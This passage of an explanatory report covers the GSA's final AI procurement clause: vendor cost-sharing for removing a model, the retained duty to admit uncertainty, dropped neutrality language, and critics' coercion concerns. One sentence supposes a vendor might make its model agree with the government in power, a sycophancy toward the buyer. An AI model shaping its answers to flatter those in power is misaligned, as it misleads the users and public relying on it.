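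| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a model after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | At most 25 percent of the value of the order |

GSA kept the duty to admit uncertainty through both rounds of comments but dropped most of the language on neutrality. Sellers may have objected less to the duty because it is easier to understand, or because a promise of "reasonable efforts" requires little of them. GSA did not concede every point, since it can now suspend a model without waiting to see whether the vendor fixes it.

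Industry and four nonprofits, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had criticized the neutrality principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman, who greeted their removal with that word and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. GSA also adopted a definition of protected government information that closely resembles one she had proposed at a public hearing in July. Sellers had a lot of influence over the clause, but the published record doesn't show which comments persuaded GSA.

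Some critics remain uneasy about the remaining clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that testing for bias is reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though he thought the final version left less room for this. A vendor under such pressure might keep its contract by making its model agree with the government in power, a form of sycophancy toward the buyer.

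The clause now applies to new contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to include it in its main contract program on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and Will describes it as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Making it permanent requires a formal rulemaking with another public comment period, which would give sellers a third chance to change it.
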